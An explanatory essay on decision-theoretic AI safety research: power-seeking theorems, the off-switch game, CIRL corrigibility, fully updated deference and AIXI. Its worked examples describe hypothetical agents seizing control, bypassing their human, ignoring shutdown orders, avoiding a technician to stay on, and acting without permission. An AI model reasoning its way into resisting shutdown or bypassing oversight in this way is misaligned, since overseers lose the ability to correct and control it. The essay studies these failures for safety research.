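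The argument fails if the two roads give different information. Suppose the left road leads to two doors, one of which hides a reward of 10, and a sign that shows which one. The right road leads to three doors, one of which hides the same reward, but has no sign. An agent that knows where the rewards are gets 10 on either side. An uncertain agent gets 10 on the left and 3.33 on average on the right. Swapping the rewards between doors doesn't change this, because the sign stays on the left. So a theorem about uncertain agents needs a symmetry in what the agent can learn as well as in where it can go. Turner and colleagues leave partial observability to future work, and they note that irregular randomness in the environment can already break the symmetry their theorem needs.

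### Agents that are not optimal

Turner extends the results beyond optimal policies in work with Prasad Tadepalli. Their theorems cover "parametrically retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. Suppose the robot at the fork goes to the best place 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. This policy isn't optimal, but swapping the rewards of the mill and the bakery still changes where the robot usually goes. The right road is still the more likely choice in the same four of the six assignments.

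An agent that weighs several candidates can also be retargetable, with the candidates and their weights as its parameters. If we swap "leave people in charge" with one of the methods in both factory candidates, the uncertain agent seizes control.

The extension also gives a lower bound on the strength of the tendency. According to Turner, a larger proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. In the factory example, if there were nine ways of seizing control instead of two, all with different mean rewards, one of them would be the best option in nine tenths of the permutations.

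Whether this applies to trained systems depends on how training works. Thorstad quotes Turner and Tadepalli, who explicitly speculate that a highly capable agent may come to pursue goals it represents internally, and that changing the reward function used in training would give it different goals. Training would then be retargetable through the reward function, and most settings of that function would produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what the theorems prove and needs its own argument.

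### Power as a range of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers an agent that moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. This setup doesn't rely on MDPs or on rewards that add up over time. Each strategy leads to a lottery, which gives the probability of every outcome. The agent has more power in one position than in another if the first lets it choose from a wider range of lotteries.

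He asks what a random agent would do. This is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and gives zero probability to caring about nothing. Tarsney compares four ways in which position S can give more power than position T:

| Position S offers | A random agent offered S or T |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in T, and others | Is more likely to choose S |
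| A range that extends beyond T's lotteries in every direction | Is almost certain to choose S |
| Every lottery in T after relabelling the outcomes, and others | Is at least as likely to choose S |
| A range that extends beyond T's relabelled lotteries in every direction | Is more likely to choose S, but not certain to |

These results cover an agent that is unsure about the world, because the trees include chance events. They cover an agent that is unsure about its own utilities only if we treat the truth about its utilities as another fact about the world and split the outcomes accordingly.

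In the factory example, the agent may gain control, wreck the factory, or leave people in charge. Without the test, both methods give the same lottery, an even chance of gaining control or wrecking the factory. If the agent leaves people in charge, that outcome is certain. None of the four relations ranks these options, so Tarsney's results don't predict what the agent will do. If the test were free, an agent that ran it could then bring about any of the three outcomes for certain. It would have every lottery available that it would have after leaving people in charge, plus others, so running the test would give it more power.

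Tarsney views information as a form of power. An agent can ignore free information, so receiving it never reduces the range of lotteries the agent can choose from and may widen it. He notes that this is closely connected to Good's theorem. An agent that leaves people in charge because it doesn't know which method works may therefore already have a reason to find out, which is a less visible way of seeking power.

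Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what a random agent will do. With five possible outcomes, an agent with a veto can rule out one, leaving the other four equally likely. An agent with a boost can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/7, leaving 1/7 for each of the others. An agent that is content with any outcome but one prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 6/7. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the boost, which gives it 3/7 instead of 1/4. So which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants.

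Which kind of power an agent seeks can also depend on what it knows. Suppose the outcomes are A, B, C, D and E, and the agent wants exactly one of the first four but doesn't know which. The four candidates are equally likely, and the agent won't learn which is true before it acts. In each candidate, the optimal policy begins with the boost, which is worth 3/7. Averaged over the candidates, A, B, C and D are worth 1/4 each and E is worth nothing, so boosting one of the first four is worth 6/7 × 1/4 = 0.214, while vetoing E is worth 0.25. The uncertain agent therefore chooses the veto, which is optimal in none of the candidates. If it were to learn what it wants after choosing between the veto and the boost but before using either, it would choose the boost.

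The incompleteness matters less when agents could gain absolute or near-absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected-utility maximiser could do better than that. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so most agents with a good chance of getting it will be tempted, unless they already expect to do very well without it or the downsides of pursuing it are large. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from the results if many agents compete, even the most powerful can't come close to absolute power, and trying to do so is risky.

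### The critics

J. Dmitri Gallow objects that it is easy to make the claim that agents want power true by definition. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he observes that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful and the claim is uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but thinks they still have consequences. For instance, an agent may risk a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position, and if that position is better in every direction, the agent will always take the risk when it is small enough.

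According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that if we assume little about how designers will build AI systems, only a few goals are convergent: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people doesn't necessarily preserve an agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this supports predictions of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents will want power enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense could be doing so to benefit humanity or save the whales.

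He also questions whether we can learn anything about real agents by counting permutations. He argues that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values gives an agent that would rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way, and adding more crimes to the list of options doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

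This needs a qualification for uncertain agents, because a permuted version of the rewards may be one of the candidates. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.99 to Thorstad's values and 0.01 to the swapped ones. Helping is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, and robbing is worth 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.99. The swapped values affect this calculation through their weight and size. The number of possible permutations makes no difference, which supports Thorstad's larger point.

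He uses the Dreamland example to challenge the counting directly. Suppose we give an agent access to a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it. If agents would tend to enter, designers have a simple way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because they would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, the number of states an action makes reachable is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Counting hyperstates would make this worse, since an agent reading a library full of irrelevant facts could arrive at an enormous number of different beliefs.

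Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They count all permutations equally, but acknowledge that some rewards are likelier in practice and that designers usually try to specify good ones. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because language models show a good understanding of morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do if it could act.

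Tarsney's position is compatible with much of this. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he is unsure how much weight to give the argument for catastrophe as a whole. But he points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be worrying. He also notes that power in his sense isn't always rivalrous. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

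An agent that is unsure of its goal may have its own reason not to disempower people if it expects to learn the goal from them. The delivery robot's expected value would fall from 9 to 5 if its owner could no longer send the address, so the robot has this reason, but only until the address arrives.

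## What uncertainty does to arguments that agents will accept being switched off

The delivery robot had a reason not to prevent its owner from sending the address. Some researchers hope that an AI system that is unsure what people want will have a similar reason to let them switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal would usually have a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite incentives to resist.

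In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the aim as building an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One proposed solution is to make the agent uncertain about its goal.

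### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this proposal as a game between a human and a machine. The machine tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure how good a certain action would be for her. It can act at once, bypassing her oversight; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means proposing the action and letting her allow it or switch the machine off. She knows the action's utility, U, but can't write her preferences down for the machine.

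Neth retells an example by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped devise the game. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice would benefit and will approve, with an average benefit of 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 on average.

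Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action with utility U. The incentive to defer is how much better deferring is than the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

This equals the smaller of two gains:

Δ = min( E[−U × (1 − π(U))], E[U × π(U)] )

When the agent defers to the human, its gain over acting at once comes from the actions she stops, and its gain over switching off comes from the actions she allows.

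By Theorem 1, a machine facing a rational human never does worse by deferring, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. A rational human stops the action only if U is negative, so the first gain can't be negative. She allows it only if U is zero or more, so the second gain can't be negative either. If U could have either sign, both gains are positive. For Rob, they are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is 8.

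The proof depends on the human's choice reflecting U. If chance decided instead, leaving the machine running with a fixed probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem that free information can't hurt, because the machine learns from the human's choice whether U is positive.

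### Breaking a tie

Each possible utility of the hotel is a candidate model. If Rob knew that the booking was worth 25 to Alice, it could get 25 either by booking at once or by proposing the booking, because she would approve. If Rob knew that the booking was worth −15, doing nothing and proposing it would both yield 0. Deferring to Alice by proposing the booking therefore ties for best in every candidate model. Uncertainty only breaks the tie, making deferring the single best policy because no other choice is optimal in all the models.

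Now suppose asking takes up Alice's time and lowers the payoff by 2. Deferring then yields 23 instead of 25 in the first case and −2 instead of 0 in the second, so it is strictly worse than the best choice in every candidate model. Its average payoff is still 18 − 2 = 16, more than the 10 from booking without asking. This is an action mismatch. If Rob first has to decide whether to consult Alice and only then whether to book, it is also a unanimity failure, because every candidate-optimal policy decides without consulting her.

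So we can't conclude that Rob will bypass Alice just because it would bypass her if it knew her preferences, whatever they were. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference either. Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks the utility is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90.

| Rob's choice | Utility from −40 to 60 | Utility from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Book without asking | 10 | 40 |
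| Defer, if asking is free | 18 | 40.5 |
| Defer, if asking costs 2 | 16 | 38.5 |

The same cost is now enough to make the agent stop deferring. If the range is 100 wide and Alice would dislike the hotel with probability b, where b is at most ½, her average loss in the bad cases is 50b, so Δ is b × 50b = 50b². Reducing b from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers Δ, the largest cost at which deferring is still worthwhile, from 8 to 0.5. At b = 0.01, Δ is only 0.005.

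Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, argue that asking a human whether to shut off usually has a drawback. They imagine a household robot that asks this before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, which would make it safe but practically useless. They also question whether a robot that sometimes acts without asking should count as incorrigible if it would still shut off when told to.

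The original game doesn't separate acting without asking from disabling the off switch, because acting at once means bypassing the human. A real assistant might book a hotel without asking and leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that one could also add a penalty for disabling the switch. If the penalty were 3 for bypassing Alice and 2 for asking her, the more confident Rob would get 37 by bypassing her and 38.5 by asking, so it would ask.

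### A human who makes mistakes

Alice always answers correctly in these examples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is often unrealistic, and describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because a toddler couldn't judge when to use it.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any beliefs about U and any pattern of human mistakes. They show that the machine's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and how likely the human is to decide correctly in each case. Acting beats deferring when

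P(good) × P(she stops it, if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she stops it, if bad) × average loss

The left side is the value she destroys by stopping good actions, and the right side is the loss she prevents by stopping bad ones.

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever is at stake. In the first hotel example, deferring is then worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 20 × ε = 18 − 26ε

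which is more than 10 as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time. In the second example, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε. As Neth calculates, Rob should then book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. He adds that Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

The error rate need not be as high as 1.2%, which may sound pessimistic for a simple question about a hotel. Neth notes that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero if Rob is confident enough. If Rob sees only a 1% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 is enough to stop him deferring to her.

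The kind of mistake also matters. If Alice approves every good booking but also half of the bad ones, deferring in the second example is worth 40.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 40.25, still more than acting. When the machine would otherwise act, a human who approves bad actions only reduces the benefit of asking, but one who rejects good actions can make asking worse than not asking.

Mistakes are also less harmful if they mostly happen when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent such a human by

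π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, Alice wrongly refuses a booking worth 10 about 12% of the time, but one worth 45 only about once in 8,000 times. In the second example she is wrong about 6% of the time overall, which is five times the earlier limit, yet deferring is still worth about 40.19. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) produces mistakes in another way, by adding random noise to the human's valuation of each option. She is then most likely to choose wrongly when the two options are nearly equal.

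Theorem 2 of *The Off-Switch Game* combines these effects for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the machine)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and she overrules the machine when she chooses something other than what it would have done by itself. The first term is the benefit of having her decision depend on U. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If approval doesn't become more likely as U increases, at least on average, the machine can't have a positive incentive to defer, however uncertain it is.

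### Hearing the answer and ignoring it

Rob can be better off not deferring, even though free information can't hurt it. According to Neth, this is because a machine that defers has to follow the human's answer as well as learn it.

Suppose that Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time in the second hotel example. Deferring to her is then worth 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would get 40, the same as without asking, because it would book the hotel whatever she said. After a "no", the probability that she would like the hotel is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098) = 0.155, so booking is still worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8.

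Neth accepts that Rob's choice is rational given its beliefs, and that it may look acceptable to us if those beliefs are reasonable. One could argue that a machine with good reason to think a human is mistaken ought to overrule her, as in the toddler's case. But the off-switch game was meant to keep us safe even if we couldn't specify the right reward function. Rob's willingness to obey depends on its prior over our preferences, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. The stakes may also be much higher than a hotel bill, as in another of Russell's examples that Neth borrows, where a machine plans to stop climate change by a method that permanently turns the sky orange.

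Some machines would refuse to hear the answer at all. As an example, suppose that Rob uses a decision rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It starts with the worst possible outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by the *square* of the probability of doing at least that well. Alice has a 90% chance of liking a holiday, which would be worth 30 to her, and a 10% chance of disliking it, which would be worth −20. Her answers are right 90% of the time. Booking without asking scores

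−20 + 0.9² × 50 = 20.5

If Rob asks, it will book after a "yes" and do nothing after a "no". The chance of avoiding the loss of 20 is then 0.99 and the chance of gaining 30 is 0.81, so asking scores

−20 + 0.99² × 20 + 0.81² × 30 = 19.3

Rob therefore books without asking, even though asking carries no penalty. It expects a "no" would persuade it to cancel, and it currently judges that the risk of cancelling a good holiday outweighs the benefit of avoiding a bad one. An agent that maximised expected utility would be willing to hear the answer, but would book anyway.

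Neth argues that machines may also doubt their own ability to learn. Updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it, and a sophisticated machine would know this. Suppose Alice is always right, but Rob thinks it has a 2% chance of storing her answer the wrong way round and acting on it without noticing. In the second hotel example, asking is then worth 39.68 again, so Rob would rather not ask.

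Neth shows that failures are possible but doesn't show that they are common. He considers the reply that machines might defer in almost all cases, and answers that a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic and that people often send misleading signals about what they want. The hotel examples suggest that failures would occur mainly in confident machines. With the wider uncertainty of the first example, Rob would keep deferring to Alice even if she were wrong 30% of the time.

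### When every candidate model is wrong

A confident machine is most dangerous when it is confident about the wrong thing. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a machine with an error in its reward function. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework for the off-switch game, in which a machine serves a human while learning what she wants.)

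In Carey's game, the machine can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, but the machine considers 0 and 1 equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the machine calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The risky option is then better than the safe one in both of the machine's candidate models, so nothing the machine learns about θ can change its choice.

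Adding an off switch to the risky path doesn't help. In both candidate models, the faulty machine has a higher expected payoff from continuing than from shutting down, so it ignores an order to stop. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average result. Since the human can never gain more than 2, her expected total is negative whatever orders she gives.

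If the designers instead hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the human can first order the safe option, then order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky path anyway. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But the benefit disappears if a faulty machine can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch.

Carey tries two ways of removing a machine's incentive to avoid being switched off. A large reward for shutting down leads even a working machine to shut down, so it achieves nothing. The other method gives the machine a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch has a slight disadvantage, but fails if it has a slight benefit, for instance because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else.

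In a comment on his post with Freedman, Gleave says that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. Carey's argument is stronger than Gleave suggests. People want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, and a mistaken prior or reward function is among the most likely failures. A guarantee that assumes both are correct fails when people most need the switch. Carey would prefer a machine whose obedience depends on much less, such as one small module that its designers have verified.

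Designers could make the machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies, to be safe. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions available. The loss is modest in the hotel example. If the true range is −10 to 90 but the designers make Rob believe it is −40 to 60, Rob will pay 2 to ask and end up with 38.5 instead of 40. Extra uncertainty helps only if it is about the right thing. Carey's faulty machine could be as unsure as possible about θ and still ignore the switch, because it is certain about the sign.

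### Fully updated deference

Even if a machine's candidate models cover everything that matters, it may defer only until it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have raised against the uncertainty approach.

An AI system considers three utility functions and begins by pursuing the first. It then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, and concludes that the first function is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. If it shuts down, the programmers will pursue the right function, though less effectively than the AI system could. Let's put some numbers on the options:

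| Policy | Second function is right | Third function is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the second function | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pursue the third function | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Pursue a compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then pursue it | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without the last option, the system should shut down. This is an action mismatch, since a system that knew the right function would carry on and get 10. With the last option, it should avoid being shut down, learn which function is right and then pursue it. A system that expects it can do this later has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

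Preventing the system from learning would not solve the problem. The system agrees to shut down only because it believes that people will do what is best according to the right function. What people do is therefore evidence about which function is right, and the system can learn by watching them. If it could observe no such evidence, it would maximise the average of the remaining functions, as if it had a fixed goal.

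Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information, and they note that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide. If asking Alice lowers the payoff by 2, but Rob can learn the same thing from her old travel diaries and lower it by only 1, reading the diaries is worth 17 and asking is worth 16.

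Gleave thinks losing corrigibility may be acceptable if a machine has learned someone's preferences perfectly. A Rob that has correctly learned Alice's preferences will book only hotels she wants. But Gleave also connects the problem to Carey's. A machine that has become certain that you love vanilla ice cream may ignore you when you ask for chocolate, because it attributes the request to a bias against admitting your plain tastes.

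Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a reply to Russell's research group. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. The AI might consult people until it learned the colour, after which it would have no further use for their opinions.

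The objection therefore depends partly on the machine having the wrong candidates or misinterpreting the evidence. Arbital agrees that if we could write a prior that reliably led to our true values, we could build a machine with that prior and let it learn. Even while the machine is still uncertain about some details, that uncertainty doesn't protect us from a mistake it is certain about, and this is the point the objection adds to Carey's.

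Arbital suggests looking for a machine that believes every conclusion it reaches about its goal will be wrong, however much evidence it considers, except the conclusion that it should shut down. It compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that whichever of two cities he chooses will turn out to be the wrong one. Arbital doesn't claim that any existing decision theory can make this work. It is difficult because a machine normally responds to evidence of a mistake by correcting it, and then trusts the corrected answer.

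### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

Alice knew everything that mattered about the hotel, but people often know less than the machines they supervise. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model a human and a machine that each see only part of the situation.

In the main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code written for either version 1.0 (legacy) or version 2.0 (modern), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table shows the value of running it.

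| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 5 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth −½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 2, so she agrees. The average over the two versions is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

The best arrangement is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The user then knows that any question concerns modern code, and agrees only if she has version 2.0. The result is

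¼ × (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) = 7/4

The optimal assistant acts without asking the user half of the time, even though she is rational, asking her carries no penalty, and they both want the same thing.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could allow only matching code, and the result would rise to ¼ × (3 + 5) = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to hers. If instead her observations add nothing to the machine's, it never needs to defer.

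Between these extremes, obvious improvements can backfire. In a second version of the game, the user may have version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees only on version 2.0, and the average result is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking averages 7/6, but the assistant can do better by running type A without asking and asking only about type B, which averages (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. So giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant send more messages can have the same effect. In some games, one extra possible message changes the best policy from always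 deferring to almost never deferring.

They ask why anyone should object to these policies, since the policies maximise the human's payoff, and answer that the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. For example, the table leaves out any upset the user might feel on finding that the assistant had run code without permission. If each such surprise were worth −2 to her, the value of the first game's best arrangement would fall from 7/4 to 3/4, and always asking would be better.

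Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that a machine of this general kind will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to, if several conditions hold, including that the machine knows what the human has observed and that she never asks for an unneeded shutdown. This fits with the finding that such a machine need not defer, since if it knows everything that would lead her to press the switch, it can shut itself down without asking.

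### Reasons to stay switched on

When Alice switches Rob off to stop a bad booking, she acts on what she knows. But shutdown can also prevent anyone from using information that hasn't arrived yet, and uncertainty can then be a reason for an agent to resist it.

The delivery robot described earlier could earn 9 by waiting an hour at the hub for its owner to radio the address. Suppose that a technician is coming in half an hour to switch it off, for reasons unrelated to the parcel, and that driving straight to either building takes 20 minutes. Avoiding the technician would reduce the robot's payoff by 1. A robot that knew the address would deliver the parcel before the technician arrived, earn 10 and have no reason to avoid the technician. A robot that was uncertain of the address and accepted the shutdown would have to guess, for an expected payoff of only 5. If it avoided the technician and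 waited for the address, it would earn 9 − 1 = 8.

Every candidate-optimal policy lets the technician switch the robot off, but the Bayes-optimal policy doesn't. This unanimity failure is the reverse of the one in the hotel example with a charge for asking. Like the lightning strike, the technician's visit gives no information about where the parcel belongs, and the shutdown would end both the robot's learning and its options. If the technician would restart the robot before the address arrived, the robot could accept the shutdown and still earn 9, so a pause gives it much less reason to resist than a permanent shutdown does.

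Freedman and Gleave show that a longer future creates the same problem even when the human's order does carry information. In their example, a machine has 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. It proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut off. The machine correctly infers that the first action is bad, but shutting down would also give up 99 chances to do something better. If it assigns equal probability to the second action being worth 1 or −1, and asking carries no penalty, staying on to propose that action has an expected value of ½ × 99 = 49.5.

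They suggest giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without shutting the machine down. If a rational human says "off" when she could have said "wait", the machine can infer that nothing it could do would be better than being switched off, so it has no reason to stay on.

This repair works only if the human chooses the right answer. Suppose that when the second action is good, she says "off" instead of "wait" 10% of the time, and when it is bad, she always says "off". After an "off", the probability that the second action is good is

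(½ × 0.1) ÷ (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1) = 1/11

If she would answer correctly the next time, staying on to ask is still worth 99/11 = 9, so the machine disobeys even though it is 91% sure she meant what she said.

The machine would obey if disobedience carried a large enough loss in its candidate models. If ignoring an order that she meant has a value of −10 to the human, staying on has an expected loss of 10/11 × 10 = 9.1, slightly more than the expected gain. With 1,000 rounds, the loss from ignoring such an order would have to be about 100 for the machine to obey. A machine with a long future may therefore need a very strong reason to accept even an order that is probably right.

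Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that their disobedient machines typically wait, ask again or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. But this depends on the machine taking the rejection as evidence against the plan. Carey's faulty machine has no candidate model in which stopping is better, so it carries on with the same plan.

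## AIXI and other agents that average over all computable worlds

Carey's faulty machine ignored the off switch because the truth was not among its candidate models. An agent could avoid this problem by considering every world that a computer could simulate. In 2000, Marcus Hutter defined such an agent, AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Nobody can build AIXI, but we can use it to check whether the best policy under uncertainty can still be optimal in none of the candidate models when the candidates include every computable world.

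### How AIXI works

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It assumes that an unknown computer program produces the observations and rewards, using only the actions taken so far. AIXI gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the probability of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple worlds.

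In the first version of the definition, the programs are deterministic, meaning that they always respond to the same actions in the same way. Bayes' rule is then easy to apply. AIXI discards every program whose output differs from what it has observed, and the rest keep their relative weights. It then follows the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(q, π)

where the sum runs over the remaining programs q, and V(q, π) is the total reward that π would earn from q. This is the Bayes-optimal policy, since rescaling the weights to sum to 1 wouldn't change which policy is best. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out that AIXI has to average and maximise in chronological order, one step at a time. If it found the best actions for each program first and averaged afterwards, it would assume that it knew which program it faced, which is the mistake QMDP makes.

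No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under these weights. But as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every individual environment.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no algorithm can converge on AIXI's policy, even if it keeps revising its answer forever. One difficulty is telling whether two actions are exactly equally good. If we accept any policy within a small fixed margin of the best, some algorithm will eventually settle on an acceptable answer, although we couldn't tell when it had.

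### Program length and the signpost

Suppose AIXI is the traveller from the signpost example, and its history has ruled out all but two programs. Program L puts the reward on the left branch and is 1 bit long, so its weight is 1/2. Program R puts the reward on the right branch and is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 16/17 and 1/17. Real programs would be much longer, but the rescaled weights depend only on the difference in length.

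The traveller should read the signpost if the detour reduces the reward by less than 10 times the smaller weight. At even odds, that limit is 5. AIXI's smaller weight is 1/17, so its limit is 10/17, or about 0.59. If the detour reduces the reward by 1, as in the original example, AIXI skips the signpost and turns left, which is worth 160/17 = 9.41 on average, compared with 9 for reading. If the detour reduces the reward by only 0.5, AIXI reads the signpost, which is optimal under neither program.

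In general, if R is d bits longer than L, AIXI reads the signpost when the cost is below 10 ÷ (1 + 2^d):

| Extra bits in R | Weight on R | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1/17 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 0.01 |

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or, in Hutter's terms, on which universal Turing machine is chosen as the reference machine. In a language that could express R in 3 bits instead of 5, AIXI would give up as much as 2 units of reward to see the signpost, so it would take the detour, which loses 1. Whether AIXI looks at the signpost can therefore depend on the choice of language, which is unrelated to the roads.

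The choice of prior matters much less for an agent that only makes predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that when a predictor that averages over all computable worlds faces a computable sequence, changing the reference machine changes its number of errors by at most a constant. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the evidence eventually outweighs the prior. AIXI's prior affects which actions it takes, and it sees only the results of those actions. Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee is possible for AIXI.

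### The mixture is one of the candidates

Hutter gives a second version of the definition, in which the candidates are probabilistic environments instead of deterministic programs. Each environment has weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. He shows that the mixtures in the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

The candidates in the second version are the "lower-semicomputable" environments. For each probability in such an environment, some program can produce rising estimates that approach the true value, though we may never be able to tell how close they are. The mixture has this property too, because we can run all the programs side by side and add a program's weight to the total whenever its output matches the observations. Hutter concludes that the mixture belongs to the class it averages over.

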